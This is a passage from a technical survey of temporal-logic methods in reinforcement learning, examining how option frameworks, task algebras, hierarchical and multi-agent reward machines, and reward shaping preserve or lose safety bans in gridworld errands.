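The office has two coffee stations, so each needs its own subgoal, c₁ and c₂, and the liveness formula becomes F((c₁ ∨ c₂) ∧ X F o). Suppose c₁ is in the side room that locks behind the agent, 5 steps from the start and 10 from the office, with one decoration in the only way out. Station c₂ is 12 steps from the start and 15 from the office. With the delivery costs and no discounting, the plan through c₁ is worth −5 − 10 − 1,000 = −1,015 and the plan through c₂ is worth −12 − 15 = −27, so the planner chooses c₂. An option rewarded only for reaching the nearest coffee would have gone to c₁. Charging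 violations to the environment therefore also helps the planner choose between subgoals, as long as it uses the office option's true cost from each station.

### What the satisfaction guarantee covers

LOF's main theorem applies when the best policy for each option always reaches its subgoal and the best high-level policy always reaches the goal state of the liveness automaton. Under these conditions, Araki and colleagues prove that LOF earns the same expected return as an optimal policy that plans over individual actions, and that it "satisfies the task specification".

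They also describe a way to meet both conditions. Every step has a finite negative reward, and an episode ends only when the agent arrives. Arriving then has a finite negative return, while never arriving has a return of minus infinity. The proofs also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state.

This shows that the agent completes the subgoals in an order that the liveness automaton accepts. But d doesn't appear in that automaton. It enters the proof only as a finite negative reward, and a route across ten decorations, with a penalty of 10,000, is still better than minus infinity. The word "satisfies" therefore covers only the liveness part. For the case where no safe route exists, the appendix states that "satisfaction of the liveness property (but not the safety property) is still guaranteed". If the only coffee station were in the side room, an agent that met every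 condition of the theorem would fetch the coffee and walk over the decorations to deliver it.

The conditions don't guarantee safety even when a safe route exists. They would still hold if the penalty for crossing a decoration were 2 instead of 1,000, and the agent would then cross one to save three steps. In the delivery gridworld, training episodes last 100 steps, so a penalty of 1,000 outweighs any detour that fits into an episode. The agent avoids the obstacles there because of the size of the penalty, which the theorem doesn't specify.

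Whether the goal or the ban takes priority also depends on the discount factor γ, which designers usually choose for other reasons. LOF allows any γ, but the return from never arriving is minus infinity only if γ = 1, the value in the experiments. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per step, wandering forever has a return of only −100. Crossing a decoration ten steps away would lose the agent about 904 from the crossing penalty alone, so wandering has the higher return. The ban then survives and the delivery fails, which is the opposite of the result with γ = 1.

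Araki and colleagues mention that one can deliberately put the ban first by ending the run at a violation, but they note that this gives up the guarantee of completing the task.

The prohibition can also be separated from the goals without turning it into a penalty. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) uses a single automaton for both. Transitions towards completion supply the reward, and transitions into failure states define regions that a separate controller keeps the agent out of by correcting its actions. This needs a model of how the agent moves. In simulation, a robot had to visit goal regions without leaving a channel, and it never left the channel during learning when the controller was on. When the nearest goal lay outside the channel, a version of the system without a learned policy drove to the edge and got stuck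 there, obeying the prohibition but leaving the task unfinished. LOF would accept the penalty and go on to the goal.

### A ban that starts with the coffee

In LOF's basic form, a safety proposition has the same cost throughout the task. This doesn't work for the server-room ban, G(c → G ¬s). If s always has a cost, the ban becomes G ¬s, and the agent takes needless detours on the way to the coffee. If s has no cost, the ban disappears, and the agent can carry its coffee through the server room without penalty. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that because they train the options independently, "when an agent reaches a new subgoal, the safety property cannot change".

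Their workaround is a "safety twin", a second proposition that is true in the same states as a subgoal but counts as a safety proposition. Let c′ be the twin of c. The liveness formula keeps c, and the safety formula becomes G(c′ → G ¬s). The safety formula has its own automaton with two states, "no coffee yet" and "coffee", and c′ moves it from the first to the second. In the "coffee" state, no label containing s has an arrow. In the "no coffee yet" state, only labels containing both c′ and s lack one. LOF charges a cost when the agent takes a step that has no arrow.

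The run continues after such a step, so an implementation must specify which state the safety automaton enters next. Keeping it in "coffee" maintains the ban for the rest of the errand and penalizes every further step in the server room. Returning it to "no coffee yet" would lift the ban after a single violation.

The twin makes the ban correct but training harder. LOF must now train each option on the product of the environment and the safety automaton, so the office option needs two behaviours. Without coffee it may cut through the server room, and with coffee it must go round. The agent needs the second behaviour for this errand, but it reaches the "coffee" state only after fetching coffee, which the office option doesn't do. Araki and colleagues therefore call for a learning algorithm that trains the policies for all safety states, including those that only a long task would reach. They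 suggest training them in parallel, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do when they reuse each experience for every state of a reward machine.

The number of options grows with the number of subgoals that trigger a ban. If three subgoals each start a separate permanent ban, the safety automaton must track which of them the agent has reached, so it needs 2³ = 8 states. An office with five subgoals then needs 40 options, one for each combination of subgoal and safety state, whereas a fixed ban needs five.

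A safety automaton also changes planning. Under a fixed ban with γ = 1, each LOF option ends at its subgoal, so its end state is known in advance. With a safety automaton, the end state also depends on the route. An office option that starts without coffee might pass over a coffee station and finish in the "coffee" state, so LOF has to learn a distribution over final safety states for each option. The current safety state must also carry over from one option to the next. If a program resets the safety automaton each time an option starts, the office option runs as though the agent had no coffee and may go through the server room, even if it was trained perfectly for the "coffee" state.

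A designer can put a ban in the liveness part by mistake. LOF uses "liveness" for any co-safe formula, and co-safe formulas may contain "until". Alpern and Schneider don't classify "p until q" as liveness, because a failure of p before q is something bad that no continuation can undo. Suppose the mail cell m and the coffee cell c are both subgoals, and the rule is ¬m U c, "no mail before the coffee". This formula is co-safe, so a designer might leave it in the liveness part. No option would then be penalized for stepping on the mail cell. The planner checks labels only where an option ends, so it would also predict success for a coffee option whose route crosses the mail cell. LOF's requirements exclude such a formula, because reaching the mail early leads to a failure state from which the goal is unreachable. The designer has to notice this and move the rule to the safety part, with twins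 for both subgoals.

### New goals and new bans

LOF's main advantage is that it can reuse options on new tasks. Araki and colleagues trained a set of options once, then gave the system four tasks: a fixed sequence, a choice between two goals, a goal that might be cancelled, and a combination of these. Value iteration found a new high-level policy in 10 to 50 steps, with no further experience of the environment. A version with Q-learning at the high level needed about 50 to 250 steps. Learning the original policy took tens of thousands.

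The ban carries over to new tasks without being restated. If a user asks the office robot to fetch the mail and forgets to add "never break a decoration", LOF's options still avoid decorations, because their training penalized breaking them. With SPECTRL, the specification for each new errand has to repeat the ban. But a LOF user can't lift the ban for one errand, such as an evacuation, by leaving it out of the formula.

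The evidence for this is narrow. Only the delivery gridworld has a forbidden region, and its four tasks all share the same ban. The other two environments, both with robot arms, have no forbidden region. The experiments therefore show that options can serve new goals in one small gridworld where the ban stays the same.

When the ban itself changes, LOF has to retrain every option. Araki and colleagues explain that a safety proposition can be true in many states, so replanning over the automaton alone can't produce the best behaviour under a new rule. An option's route and the single recorded reward that the planner uses to judge it both reflect the old penalties. If the designer removes a ban, the old options keep making the detour, which wastes time but does no harm. If the designer adds one, say on the server room, the old office option still goes through that room, and the planner has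 no basis for preferring another route because the recorded reward leaves out the new penalty.

LOF, DiRL and GenZ-LTL need different amounts of retraining when goals or bans change. Five goals and four hazards give 80 combinations of a goal and a set of bans. LOF trains options for five of these, all with the same set of bans, and has to train five more for each new set. If a new ban covers one leg of the errand, DiRL has to retrain only the policy for that leg, while LOF has to retrain all its options. But DiRL can reuse its edge policies in a new task only if the new edges have the same requirements and starting regions. GenZ-LTL has a single policy, which needs no retraining for a new goal or ban if it has learned to handle the new combination.

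*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* separates safety from liveness in each state of the task automaton. It finds the failure states, from which no path leads to acceptance. The agent must not satisfy the condition on any arrow from the current automaton state to a failure state. The remaining arrows supply the subgoals. For the errand with the server-room ban, this gives the same avoid sets as GenZ-LTL, which change once the agent has the coffee, so the method does not need a safety twin. Like GenZ-LTL, it needs a translator that keeps the failure state.

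It trains one policy for all the goals in a single formula, so it doesn't reuse options across tasks as LOF does. The paper argues that earlier methods need a separate skill for every automaton edge, or a separate policy for every safety constraint in the task, "except for limited classes of safety constraints". LOF with a fixed ban appears to be one of the exceptions, since it needs only one option per subgoal. The criticism largely applies to LOF when bans start partway through a task, because each option then has to learn a behaviour for every state of the safety automaton.

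## Subtasks that carry only a goal

DiRL, GenZ-LTL and LOF each include the avoidance requirement in every subtask, as a safe set, an avoid set or a penalty. Other methods of dividing a task give each subtask only its goal. The omission is easy to overlook because the subtask's formula may still contain ¬d, or the machine that launched the subtask may still have a failure state.

### "Not" as a rule about where to stop

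*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) combines learned skills with "and", "or" and "not", without further training. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) summarizes the method. A Q-value is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The algebra uses an extended Q-value, Q̄(s, g, a), which also specifies the goal g where the agent must finish. Finishing at any other goal brings a large penalty. In each state, the agent takes the action from the goal-action pair with the highest value.

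The three operations are simple arithmetic on these values:

- "1 and 2" is min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂).
- "1 or 2" is max(Q̄₁, Q̄₂).
- "not 1" is (Q̄_U + Q̄_∅) − Q̄₁, where Q̄_U belongs to a task in which every goal pays the highest reward and Q̄_∅ to one in which every goal pays the lowest.

In a deterministic environment, where each action has one outcome, an extended Q-value has two parts. One is C, the (negative) reward for the steps on the best route to g that starts with action a. The other is R(g), the reward for finishing at g. So Q̄ = C + R(g), Q̄_U = C + R_max and Q̄_∅ = C + R_min, and therefore

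¬Q̄ = C + (R_max + R_min − R(g)).

"Not" swaps the good and bad final rewards but leaves C unchanged, so it doesn't affect the route to a given goal. Suppose each step has a reward of −0.1, a correct finish has a reward of 2 and a wrong one −0.1. The coffee station is 10 steps away and the mail is 6. For the task "coffee", the coffee station has a value of 1.0 and the mail −0.7. For "not coffee", the coffee station has a value of −1.1 and the mail 1.4. The agent therefore takes the shortest route to the mail, even if that route crosses a coffee station.

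This matters when a task is split along an automaton. In the coffee automaton, the arrow from the start state to "has coffee" has the condition c ∧ ¬d. A planner might pass that condition to the Boolean algebra as the subtask. The resulting skill ends at a coffee station with no decoration on it, but the agent may walk over decorations on the way, because the arrow's condition applies only to the last step. The ban on stepping on decorations before that comes from the loop at the start state, whose condition is ¬c ∧ ¬d, and from the arrow to failure. The planner has passed on neither.

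*Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) calls this the "reachability-only" meaning of "not" and illustrates it with a waste truck. The truck collects from M residential or commercial zones and delivers to one of N processing plants, each of which handles some combination of trash, recycling and hazardous waste. It must avoid residential zones while it carries hazardous waste. The task for a truck with a mixed load is T ∧ H ∧ ¬R, where T, H and R stand for a trash plant, a hazardous-waste plant and a residential zone.

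Under the reachability-only meaning, ¬R only prevents the truck from ending its route in a residential zone. If no plant that takes both kinds of waste is in a residential zone, every goal that satisfies T ∧ H already satisfies ¬R, so adding ¬R does not change the truck's route.

Forbidding residential zones permanently would not work either, because the truck has to collect waste from them. The state could include a variable for whether the truck is carrying hazardous waste, but Leahy and colleagues point out that this, like LOF's safety automaton, scales badly as conditions are added. Training a separate policy for each case takes M + 2N policies, since each plant needs one policy that avoids residential zones and one that doesn't. With 20 zones and 5 plants, that is 30 policies, while Leahy and colleagues' method needs six, one for each of the five types of zone and one for avoiding residential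 zones.

### Pure, minimum-violation and prioritized-safety paths

To give "not" a meaning that covers the journey, Leahy and colleagues look at the sequence of symbols that the truck produces on its way. A symbol appears only when the label changes, so driving ten blocks through one residential zone produces a single R. A run satisfies a formula if its last symbol does. They then define three kinds of successful path:

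- A *pure* path produces one symbol, the one that satisfies the formula at the end.
- A *minimum-violation* path applies when the run produces more than one symbol. It reaches the goal with as few symbols as possible.
- A *prioritized-safety* path reaches the goal without ever producing a symbol that satisfies a chosen "bad" formula, such as R. Among the paths that manage this, it has the fewest symbols.

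The method trains agents to prefer these paths by penalizing bad steps, and the penalty grows by a large factor from one kind of bad step to the next.

A minimum-violation path can still break an absolute ban, because it is chosen by counting zones, whether they are forbidden or permitted. Suppose one route to the plant crosses a forbidden residential zone, and the only alternative crosses a commercial zone and then a recycling plant. The first route produces two symbols, including the final one, and the second produces three, so the minimum-violation truck drives its hazardous load through the residential zone.

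The words "and not residential" still have no effect on the route. Leahy and colleagues keep the same "not" operation for minimum-violation skills, and prove it correct by showing that a task and its negation differ only in the reward at the end. The penalties for crossing zones are the same with and without ¬R in the formula. The method does make the agent generally reluctant to enter any labelled zone that isn't the goal.

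This makes some results look better than they are. If a pure path exists, an optimal minimum-violation truck takes it, so it obeys the ban. But it would take the same path without the ban, and it also avoids commercial zones it is free to use, even if this means a long detour.

Leahy and colleagues demonstrate the failure in a small grid designed to produce it. The task is A ∧ B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D, and they calculate optimal policies, so imperfect learning does not cause the failure. When every state has a pure path to the goal, avoiding C and D causes no difficulty. Labeling one more cell E removes the pure path from some states. From those states, the minimum-violation policy crosses the D region, although the formula negates D.

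Prioritized safety gives the ban priority, but only through extra training. The method trains a separate skill for "not R", with a higher penalty for every step in a residential zone, instead of calculating "not R" from the skill for R. Combined with the skills for T and H, this skill makes the truck take the longer route.

Two such skills may combine incorrectly. Suppose the truck has to avoid both residential and commercial zones, with a separate skill for each ban. The "not residential" skill records its best route to the plant, which may go through a commercial zone, and the "not commercial" skill may likewise record a route through a residential zone. A route through a recycling plant would satisfy both bans, but neither skill has recorded it because each had a shorter option. For any action that leaves its best route, a skill records the value of stepping off and returning, which is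 only two steps worse than staying on the route.

When "and" takes the smaller of the two skills' values, each forbidden route gets a very low value because one of the skills penalizes it heavily. Stepping aside gets a high value from both skills, since each value is calculated as if the truck will then return to that skill's preferred route. So the truck steps aside, faces the same choice again, and can go back and forth forever, obeying the ban but never delivering its load. Leahy and colleagues call this chattering. In their grid, it appears when they combine separately trained skills for ¬C and ¬D.

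They offer two remedies. The designer can train one skill for each set of bans that users might request. With the five goals and four hazards from earlier, this takes five goal skills and up to 2⁴ − 1 = 15 avoidance skills, for a total of 20 instead of 80. In the grid, a single skill for ¬C ∧ ¬D removed the chattering, and the policy went through E. Alternatively, the designer can record extra routes for each goal, including routes that may pass through particular regions at a lower penalty. This allows arbitrary combinations of bans, but covering every case multiplies the size of the table by 2^|G|, where G is the set of labelled states. The truck map has eight labelled states, so the factor would be 256.

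Even with these remedies, the proof covers prioritized safety only when a path free of bad states exists. Otherwise, chattering can still occur. The proofs also assume that the environment is deterministic and that the skills have reached their optimal values. Leahy and colleagues say that the assumption of determinism can easily be relaxed in practice, but on a slippery floor the agent can't be certain of staying out of a region it passes close to.

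### Experiments with these skills

Leahy and colleagues tested the method in three environments. The first was a grid in which they calculated optimal policies by value iteration. The second was a grid with items to collect, which the agent saw as images. The third was a physics simulation in which the agent applied a force in two dimensions and received 96 distance-like readings.

In the image grid, the penalties made learning harder, so training had three stages. The agent first learned to reach items without penalties, which took about one million steps. It then trained with penalties for less than another million steps, and finally for 20,000 to 60,000 steps on layouts with closely spaced items. In the physics simulation, each goal had its own policy, which trained for up to four million steps on random layouts. For the demonstrations, the policies trained for another million steps on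 the same layout that was demonstrated.

The third environment also required a change to the method because its actions are continuous. The agent can't compare every action, so for "1 and 2" it follows whichever policy predicts the lower value for its own best action. A policy that predicts a penalty can therefore override one that doesn't. "Not" can't be calculated in this setting, so each negated task must be trained separately.

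Leahy and colleagues compare the new method with the reachability-only baseline solely in pictures, which show one trajectory for each method on the task "square" and on "square and not purple". The baseline takes the shortest path to the square, through any items in the way, while the new method goes around them. The policies shown are the best from four random seeds, and the paper reports no violation rate for either method. The pictures therefore show that the new method can avoid items, but not how often it fails to or how a typical seed performs.

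Leahy and colleagues estimated total training time by multiplying the measured time for one skill by the number of skills each approach would need. By this estimate, learning every possible set of bans in advance would still take far less time than learning every combination of tasks separately.

### Machines that call other machines

A reward machine can also lose a ban when it delegates part of its task to another reward machine. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) allows one machine to call another, much as a program calls a function. In the paper's crafting game, the machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and another for leather. Several tasks can then share the same machines.

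Each arrow has a formula, called its context, and names a machine to call. The agent moves along the arrow by satisfying the context and then completing the called machine. An arrow that needs no further work calls a trivial machine that returns immediately. A stack records which machine to return to after each call.

When a new label arrives, the hierarchy updates by three rules:

1. If the running machine has reached an accepting state and another machine called it, control returns to the caller.
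2. If the label satisfies the context of an arrow from the running machine's current state, and also the first step of the machine that this arrow calls, the call begins.
3. Otherwise nothing changes.

All three rules depend only on the machine currently running, so the caller's arrows, including those to failure, have no effect until the called machine returns.

For an example, suppose that the office robot has to brew the coffee itself. It must fetch beans (b) and take them to the coffee machine (c), then bring the coffee to the office (o), and never step on a decoration (d). The main machine, Errand, has these arrows:

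- From "start", call Brew with context ¬d, then move to "has coffee".
- From "has coffee", on o ∧ ¬d, move to "done".
- From either state, on d, move to failure.

Brew has one arrow on b, from "empty" to "has beans", and one on c, from "has beans" to "finished". It has no arrow on d. The table shows a run in which the robot steps on a decoration while carrying the beans.

| Label | Machine and state afterwards | Reason |
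|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Errand, "start" | No arrow applies |
| {b} | Brew, "has beans" | The context ¬d and Brew's first step both hold |
| {d} | Brew, "has beans" | Brew has no arrow for d |
| {c} | Errand, "has coffee" | Brew finishes and returns control |
| {o} | Errand, "done" | The task succeeds |

The robot breaks a decoration and receives the full reward. If it had broken one before fetching the beans, or after getting the coffee, the run would have failed. The ban applies only while Errand itself is running.

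The context ¬d on the call ensures that the robot isn't on a decoration when it picks up the beans. It has no effect after that, because a context "only lasts for a single transition", as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues explain. The call needs this context because the definition requires the machine to be deterministic, and without ¬d the label {b, d} would both start Brew and send Errand to failure.

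The gap would exist even without the stack. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy can be converted into a single machine that accepts and rejects the same traces. They copy the called machine's arrows into the caller and add the context only to the arrows that leave the called machine's initial state. For this task, the single machine has failure arrows from "start" and "has coffee" but none from "has beans". The task itself now permits broken decorations at that stage, so even a perfect learner has no reason to avoid them.

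Furelos-Blanco and colleagues make rejecting states global, so reaching one in any machine fails the whole task. The designer can therefore restore the ban by adding a failure arrow on d to each unfinished state of Brew. In a deeper hierarchy, every level needs these arrows, because a machine that calls others also runs between those calls.

Adding failure arrows takes little work if the ban applies everywhere. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which each machine calls the one below it twice. At a height of ten, the hierarchy has 30 states, and the 20 unfinished ones each need a failure arrow. The equivalent single machine has 1,025 states and would need 1,024 arrows. If the ban applies to only one caller, sharing becomes a problem because a failure arrow in Brew applies to every task that calls Brew. The designer then needs a second copy of Brew, without the arrow, for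 tasks that permit decorations.

Their experiments show a hierarchy in which the ban does reach every machine. Some versions of the crafting grid contain lava, and some versions of a game with moving balls contain balls that the agent must not touch. The environment ends the episode when the agent touches either. In these tests the method learned the machines from recorded runs, and it shared the failed runs across all tasks, so each machine had to have its own rejecting states. This increased the time needed to learn all the machines, averaged over five runs:

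| Environment | Without hazards | With hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 1,010 s | 1,623 s |
| Four rooms | 1,032 s | 1,477 s |
| Moving balls | 35 s | 67 s |

The policies learned to avoid lava because the environment ended the episode, not because the machine had a rejecting state. At the lowest level, an option gets a reward of 1 when the current label satisfies its formula and 0 otherwise, and its future value drops to zero if the environment reports a dead end. An option for "beans and not decoration" therefore treats ¬d as a condition on the moment of arrival, as the Boolean algebra does. If breaking a decoration doesn't end the episode, the option doesn't learn to avoid breaking one along the way, even if the machine has transitions to a rejecting state. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they assume all tasks share the same dead ends, and for future work they suggest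 policies that take the dead ends as an input.

### Dividing a task among agents

When several agents share a task, each usually has only part of the information. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) splits the team's reward machine into one local machine for each agent, so that the agents can train separately. These machines take single events as input instead of sets of propositions, and each agent i receives the events in a set Σᵢ.

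To build the local machine, the method merges any two states of the team machine if an event outside Σᵢ leads from one to the other, since the agent can't tell them apart. If the same visible event then leads from one merged state to two different states, the method merges those two as well. A merged state counts as success if any of its members does. Any event that the agent doesn't receive, including a forbidden one, therefore disappears from its local machine.

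Splitting a task can remove more than the "always avoid" requirement. Suppose a courier robot receives only c and o, and a second robot, which monitors the decorations, receives only d. Because the courier can't see d, its local machine merges "start", "has coffee" and the failure state into one state, where c changes nothing and o leads to success. The courier's task is now to reach the office, with no need to get coffee or avoid decorations.

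Neary and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. The team machine must be *bisimilar* to the parallel composition of the local machines, which runs them side by side and moves them together on events they share. Two machines are bisimilar if each can match every transition and reward of the other. They prove that, under this condition, a sequence of events completes the team task if and only if every agent's view of that sequence completes that agent's local task.

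The split in the coffee example fails this test. If the courier goes straight to the office, its local machine reaches a successful state. The monitor's local machine merges "start", "has coffee" and "done" because it receives neither c nor o, so it counts as successful from the beginning. Both local tasks are complete, but the team machine is still in its start state. Neary and colleagues suggest that the designer then give the agents more events and test again. If the courier also receives d, its local machine is the same as the team machine and the condition holds.

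The labels must also satisfy the condition that an event occurs if and only if each agent that receives it would report it based on its own state and local machine. This excludes the case where the courier's steps break the decorations but only the monitor receives d, because the monitor's own state doesn't determine whether a decoration breaks. The agents must also communicate whenever a shared event occurs, so that their machines change state together.

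If all these conditions hold, the team's probability of success is at most that of its least reliable agent and at least the sum of the N agents' probabilities minus (N − 1). For ten agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is only 50%.

Training also causes a problem for forbidden events that agents share. Each agent trains without teammates to confirm a shared event, so the method simulates the confirmation at random, with probability 0.3 each time in Neary and colleagues' experiments. Missed confirmations only delay the agent when the event is a goal. When the event is forbidden, that probability means 70% of violations go uncounted in training, although teammates would confirm every one in the real task.

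With their discount factor of 0.9, a shortcut across one decoration that saves k steps is worth taking in training if 0.7 > 0.9^k, that is, when k is at least 4. The courier could therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still learn to break decorations. The theorem covers only what the machines require of the agents, not how well the training signal reflects those requirements.

The experiments had no forbidden events. In two of the three tasks, the agents had to meet and then go to separate goals. In the third, they had to press buttons to open coloured barriers that physically blocked their way. Neary and colleagues measured the median number of steps to completion over ten runs. With ten agents, those trained with their method quickly learned to finish the meeting task, while those trained with the baselines never did. This is evidence that agents can train separately for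 joint goals, but it doesn't show that they would respect a joint ban.

Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, study a task in which the ban does matter. A room is flooding. Agent 1 has to close a pipe and unlock a door, in either order, and agent 2 has to go through the door and power a generator. If agent 2 powers the generator before the pipe is closed, the team machine enters an unsafe state from which the team can't earn any reward. Agent 2 is notified when the door is unlocked but not when the pipe is closed.

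The merging rules make the forbidden action count as a success. Agent 2 can't distinguish "door open, pipe open" from "door open, pipe closed", so its local machine merges them. Powering the generator leads from the first to the unsafe state and from the second to completion, so the rules merge those two outcomes as well. Because the merged state includes completion, agent 2 receives a reward of 1 even if it powers the generator in a flooded room. Agent 1's local machine is complete once the door is open and the pipe is closed, in either order. If the door is opened, then the generator is powered, then the pipe is closed, both agents complete their local tasks but the team fails.

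The bisimilarity test detects this. As Corazza and colleagues describe the algorithm, the test runs before training and rejects any task that fails, so no agent learns from the faulty machines. But it also rejects a task the agents could perform, since agent 1 could close the pipe before unlocking the door.

The task would become acceptable if agent 2 could receive the pipe event, but that requires another communication channel. Corazza and colleagues instead relax the test, using knowledge about the order in which events can occur. They prove that any task that passes the original test also passes the relaxed one. For example, if the door can't be unlocked until the pipe is closed, the team can never reach the unsafe state, so it doesn't matter that agent 2's machine treats that state as a success. The ban then depends on this knowledge being correct, because agent 2's local task doesn't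 require it to wait if the door can open early.

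## What the learner is rewarded for: ending the run, penalties and hard constraints

A complete avoid set, or a failure arrow in every state of the machine, changes what a policy does only if violations have a consequence for the learner. The simplest consequence is ending the run.

### The reward for a single option

Toro Icarte and colleagues give each option a reward of its own. Take the option that should move the reward machine from state u to state u*. On every step, the option receives the machine's ordinary reward, plus

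- a bonus r⁺ if the step moves the machine to u*,
- a penalty r⁻ if the step moves the machine to any state other than u and u*,
- nothing extra if the machine stays in u.

In the coffee machine the ordinary reward is 0 until delivery, so the option for fetching coffee is rewarded only through r⁺ and r⁻. For their two gridworlds, Toro Icarte and colleagues set r⁺ = 1 and r⁻ = 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Fetching the coffee earns 1, and breaking a decoration earns 0, the same as a step along an empty corridor. They left out the options that would earn a bonus for breaking a decoration. The remaining options are deterred from breaking one only because doing so ends the run and loses the bonus.

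The learner discovers this by breaking decorations. Every estimated value starts at 2, the most any option in the coffee task can earn, so the learner tries each action at least once. With a learning rate of 0.5, each breakage halves the estimate for that step, from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If a clean route is worth 0.478, the learner has to take the breaking step three times before it prefers the clean route. Each experience updates all the options, so breaking a decoration on the way to the mail also changes the coffee option's estimates. Even after the learner prefers the clean route, it takes a random action on one step in ten during training.

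Making r⁻ more negative discourages violations, but it equally discourages progress by another route. Suppose the task is to bring both coffee and mail. The option for fetching coffee first incurs r⁻ if it breaks a decoration, and also if it passes over the mail cell, because picking up the mail moves the machine to a state that isn't this option's target. If one route crosses the mail and an equally long one crosses a decoration, the option gets the same return from both. Setting r⁻ to −10 makes it take long detours around the mail as well. A designer can avoid this by putting the penalty on the machine's failure arrows instead. Every option's reward includes the ordinary reward, so a value of −1 on those arrows penalizes violations in every option without adding a penalty for picking up the mail.

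The formula in Toro Icarte and colleagues' paper is also broader than their explanation of it. It applies r⁻ whenever the machine fails to move to u*, which includes every step on which it stays in u. This makes no difference when r⁻ = 0, but when r⁻ = −1, a program that follows the formula penalizes the agent for each step of walking. An 8-step clean route to the coffee then has a return of −4.74, while breaking a decoration at the second step has a return of −1.9, so the option learns to end the run quickly.

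### Two routes to the coffee

A small example shows how much the training signal matters. One route to the coffee takes 4 steps and crosses a decoration at step 2. The other is clean but takes 8 steps. Fetching the coffee earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted reward for the coffee is 0.9³ = 0.729 by the short route and 0.9⁷ = 0.478 by the long one. The table shows the return from each route under six training signals. The last column shows what the learner does if the clean route doesn't exist and its only alternative to the short route is to wander without coffee, for a return of 0.

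| What a broken decoration does in training | Short route | Clean route | Choice | With no clean route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reach-only) | 0.729 | 0.478 | crosses | crosses |
| Ends the run, r⁻ = 0 | 0 | 0.478 | detours | indifferent |
| Ends the run, r⁻ = −1 | −0.9 | 0.478 | detours | stays away |
| Costs 0.2, run continues | 0.549 | 0.478 | crosses | crosses |
| Costs 0.5, run continues | 0.279 | 0.478 | detours | crosses |
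| Costs 1, run continues | −0.171 | 0.478 | detours | stays away |

If the run continues after a violation, the penalty x applies at step 2, so the short route is worth 0.729 − 0.9x. The learner takes the detour only if x is more than about 0.28. If no route obeys the ban, it stays away only if x is more than 0.81. With a penalty between these values, the learner obeys the ban only on maps that have a detour.

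Ending the run with r⁻ = 0 is enough to make the learner take the detour. When there is no clean route, however, wandering and breaking a decoration are both worth 0, so any policy is optimal, including one that walks straight onto the decoration. In practice, the learner's initial value estimates would probably determine which it does. The estimate for an uneventful step falls by about 5% with each update if its neighbours have similar values, while the estimate for breaking a decoration halves, so the learner would lean towards wandering. Different initial values could reverse this.

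Now suppose the floor is slippery and the short route only passes beside the decoration, but the agent slips onto the decoration with probability p. With r⁻ = 0, the short route is worth 0.729 × (1 − p), so the learner risks a violation to save four steps whenever p is below 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 4%.

A penalty reduces the risk that the learner accepts, but never to zero. With r⁻ = −1 on the failure arrow, the highest risk it accepts is about 15%. With −10 it is 2.6%, and with −100 it is 0.28%. The agent therefore weighs the risk of violating the "never" requirement against the detour that would avoid it, instead of ruling out violations.

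### A reward for breaking decorations

One technique that Toro Icarte and colleagues use to speed up learning, potential-based reward shaping, rewards the agent for breaking a decoration. It assigns each state a number Φ, called a potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step.

To choose the potentials, Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the reward machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can pick any label at each step. The best return is then 1 from "has coffee" and 0.9 from the start state. The potentials are the negatives of these values, −1 and −0.9, and every terminal state has potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are:

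| Event | Shaping reward | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful step without coffee | 0.09 | 0 |
| Fetching the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Uneventful step with coffee | 0.1 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0.9 | 0 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 1.0 | 0 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1.0 | 1 |

Shaping adds the same total to every run, although an agent that looked only one step ahead would head for the nearest decoration. The shaping term at step t, counted from 0, has weight γᵗ, so it contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(next) − γᵗΦ(current). Over a run, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. The last is 0 if the run ends in a terminal state, and its discounted value shrinks to 0 if the run goes on forever. The total is therefore −Φ(start), which is 0.9.

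An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9. If it breaks one on the second step instead, it gets 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9. If it wanders forever, it gets 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. If it delivers the coffee, it gets 0.9 plus the real reward. Shaping adds the same amount in each case, so the optimal policy is the same as without shaping.

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that they can't fix the odd-looking reward by giving the failure state a worse potential, because the theory requires all terminal states to have the same potential. If the failure state had a potential of −5, a run of length T that ended there would lose an extra 5γᵀ. This penalty would change which policies are optimal. A designer might want that change on a slippery floor, but the penalty would no longer count as shaping.

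The equality also depends on how the program ends episodes. If it stops each run after ten steps and treats the stop as an ending without setting the potential to 0, wandering earns only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), about 0.59. Breaking a decoration before the limit still earns 0.9, so an agent that doesn't yet know where the coffee is would learn to break decorations.

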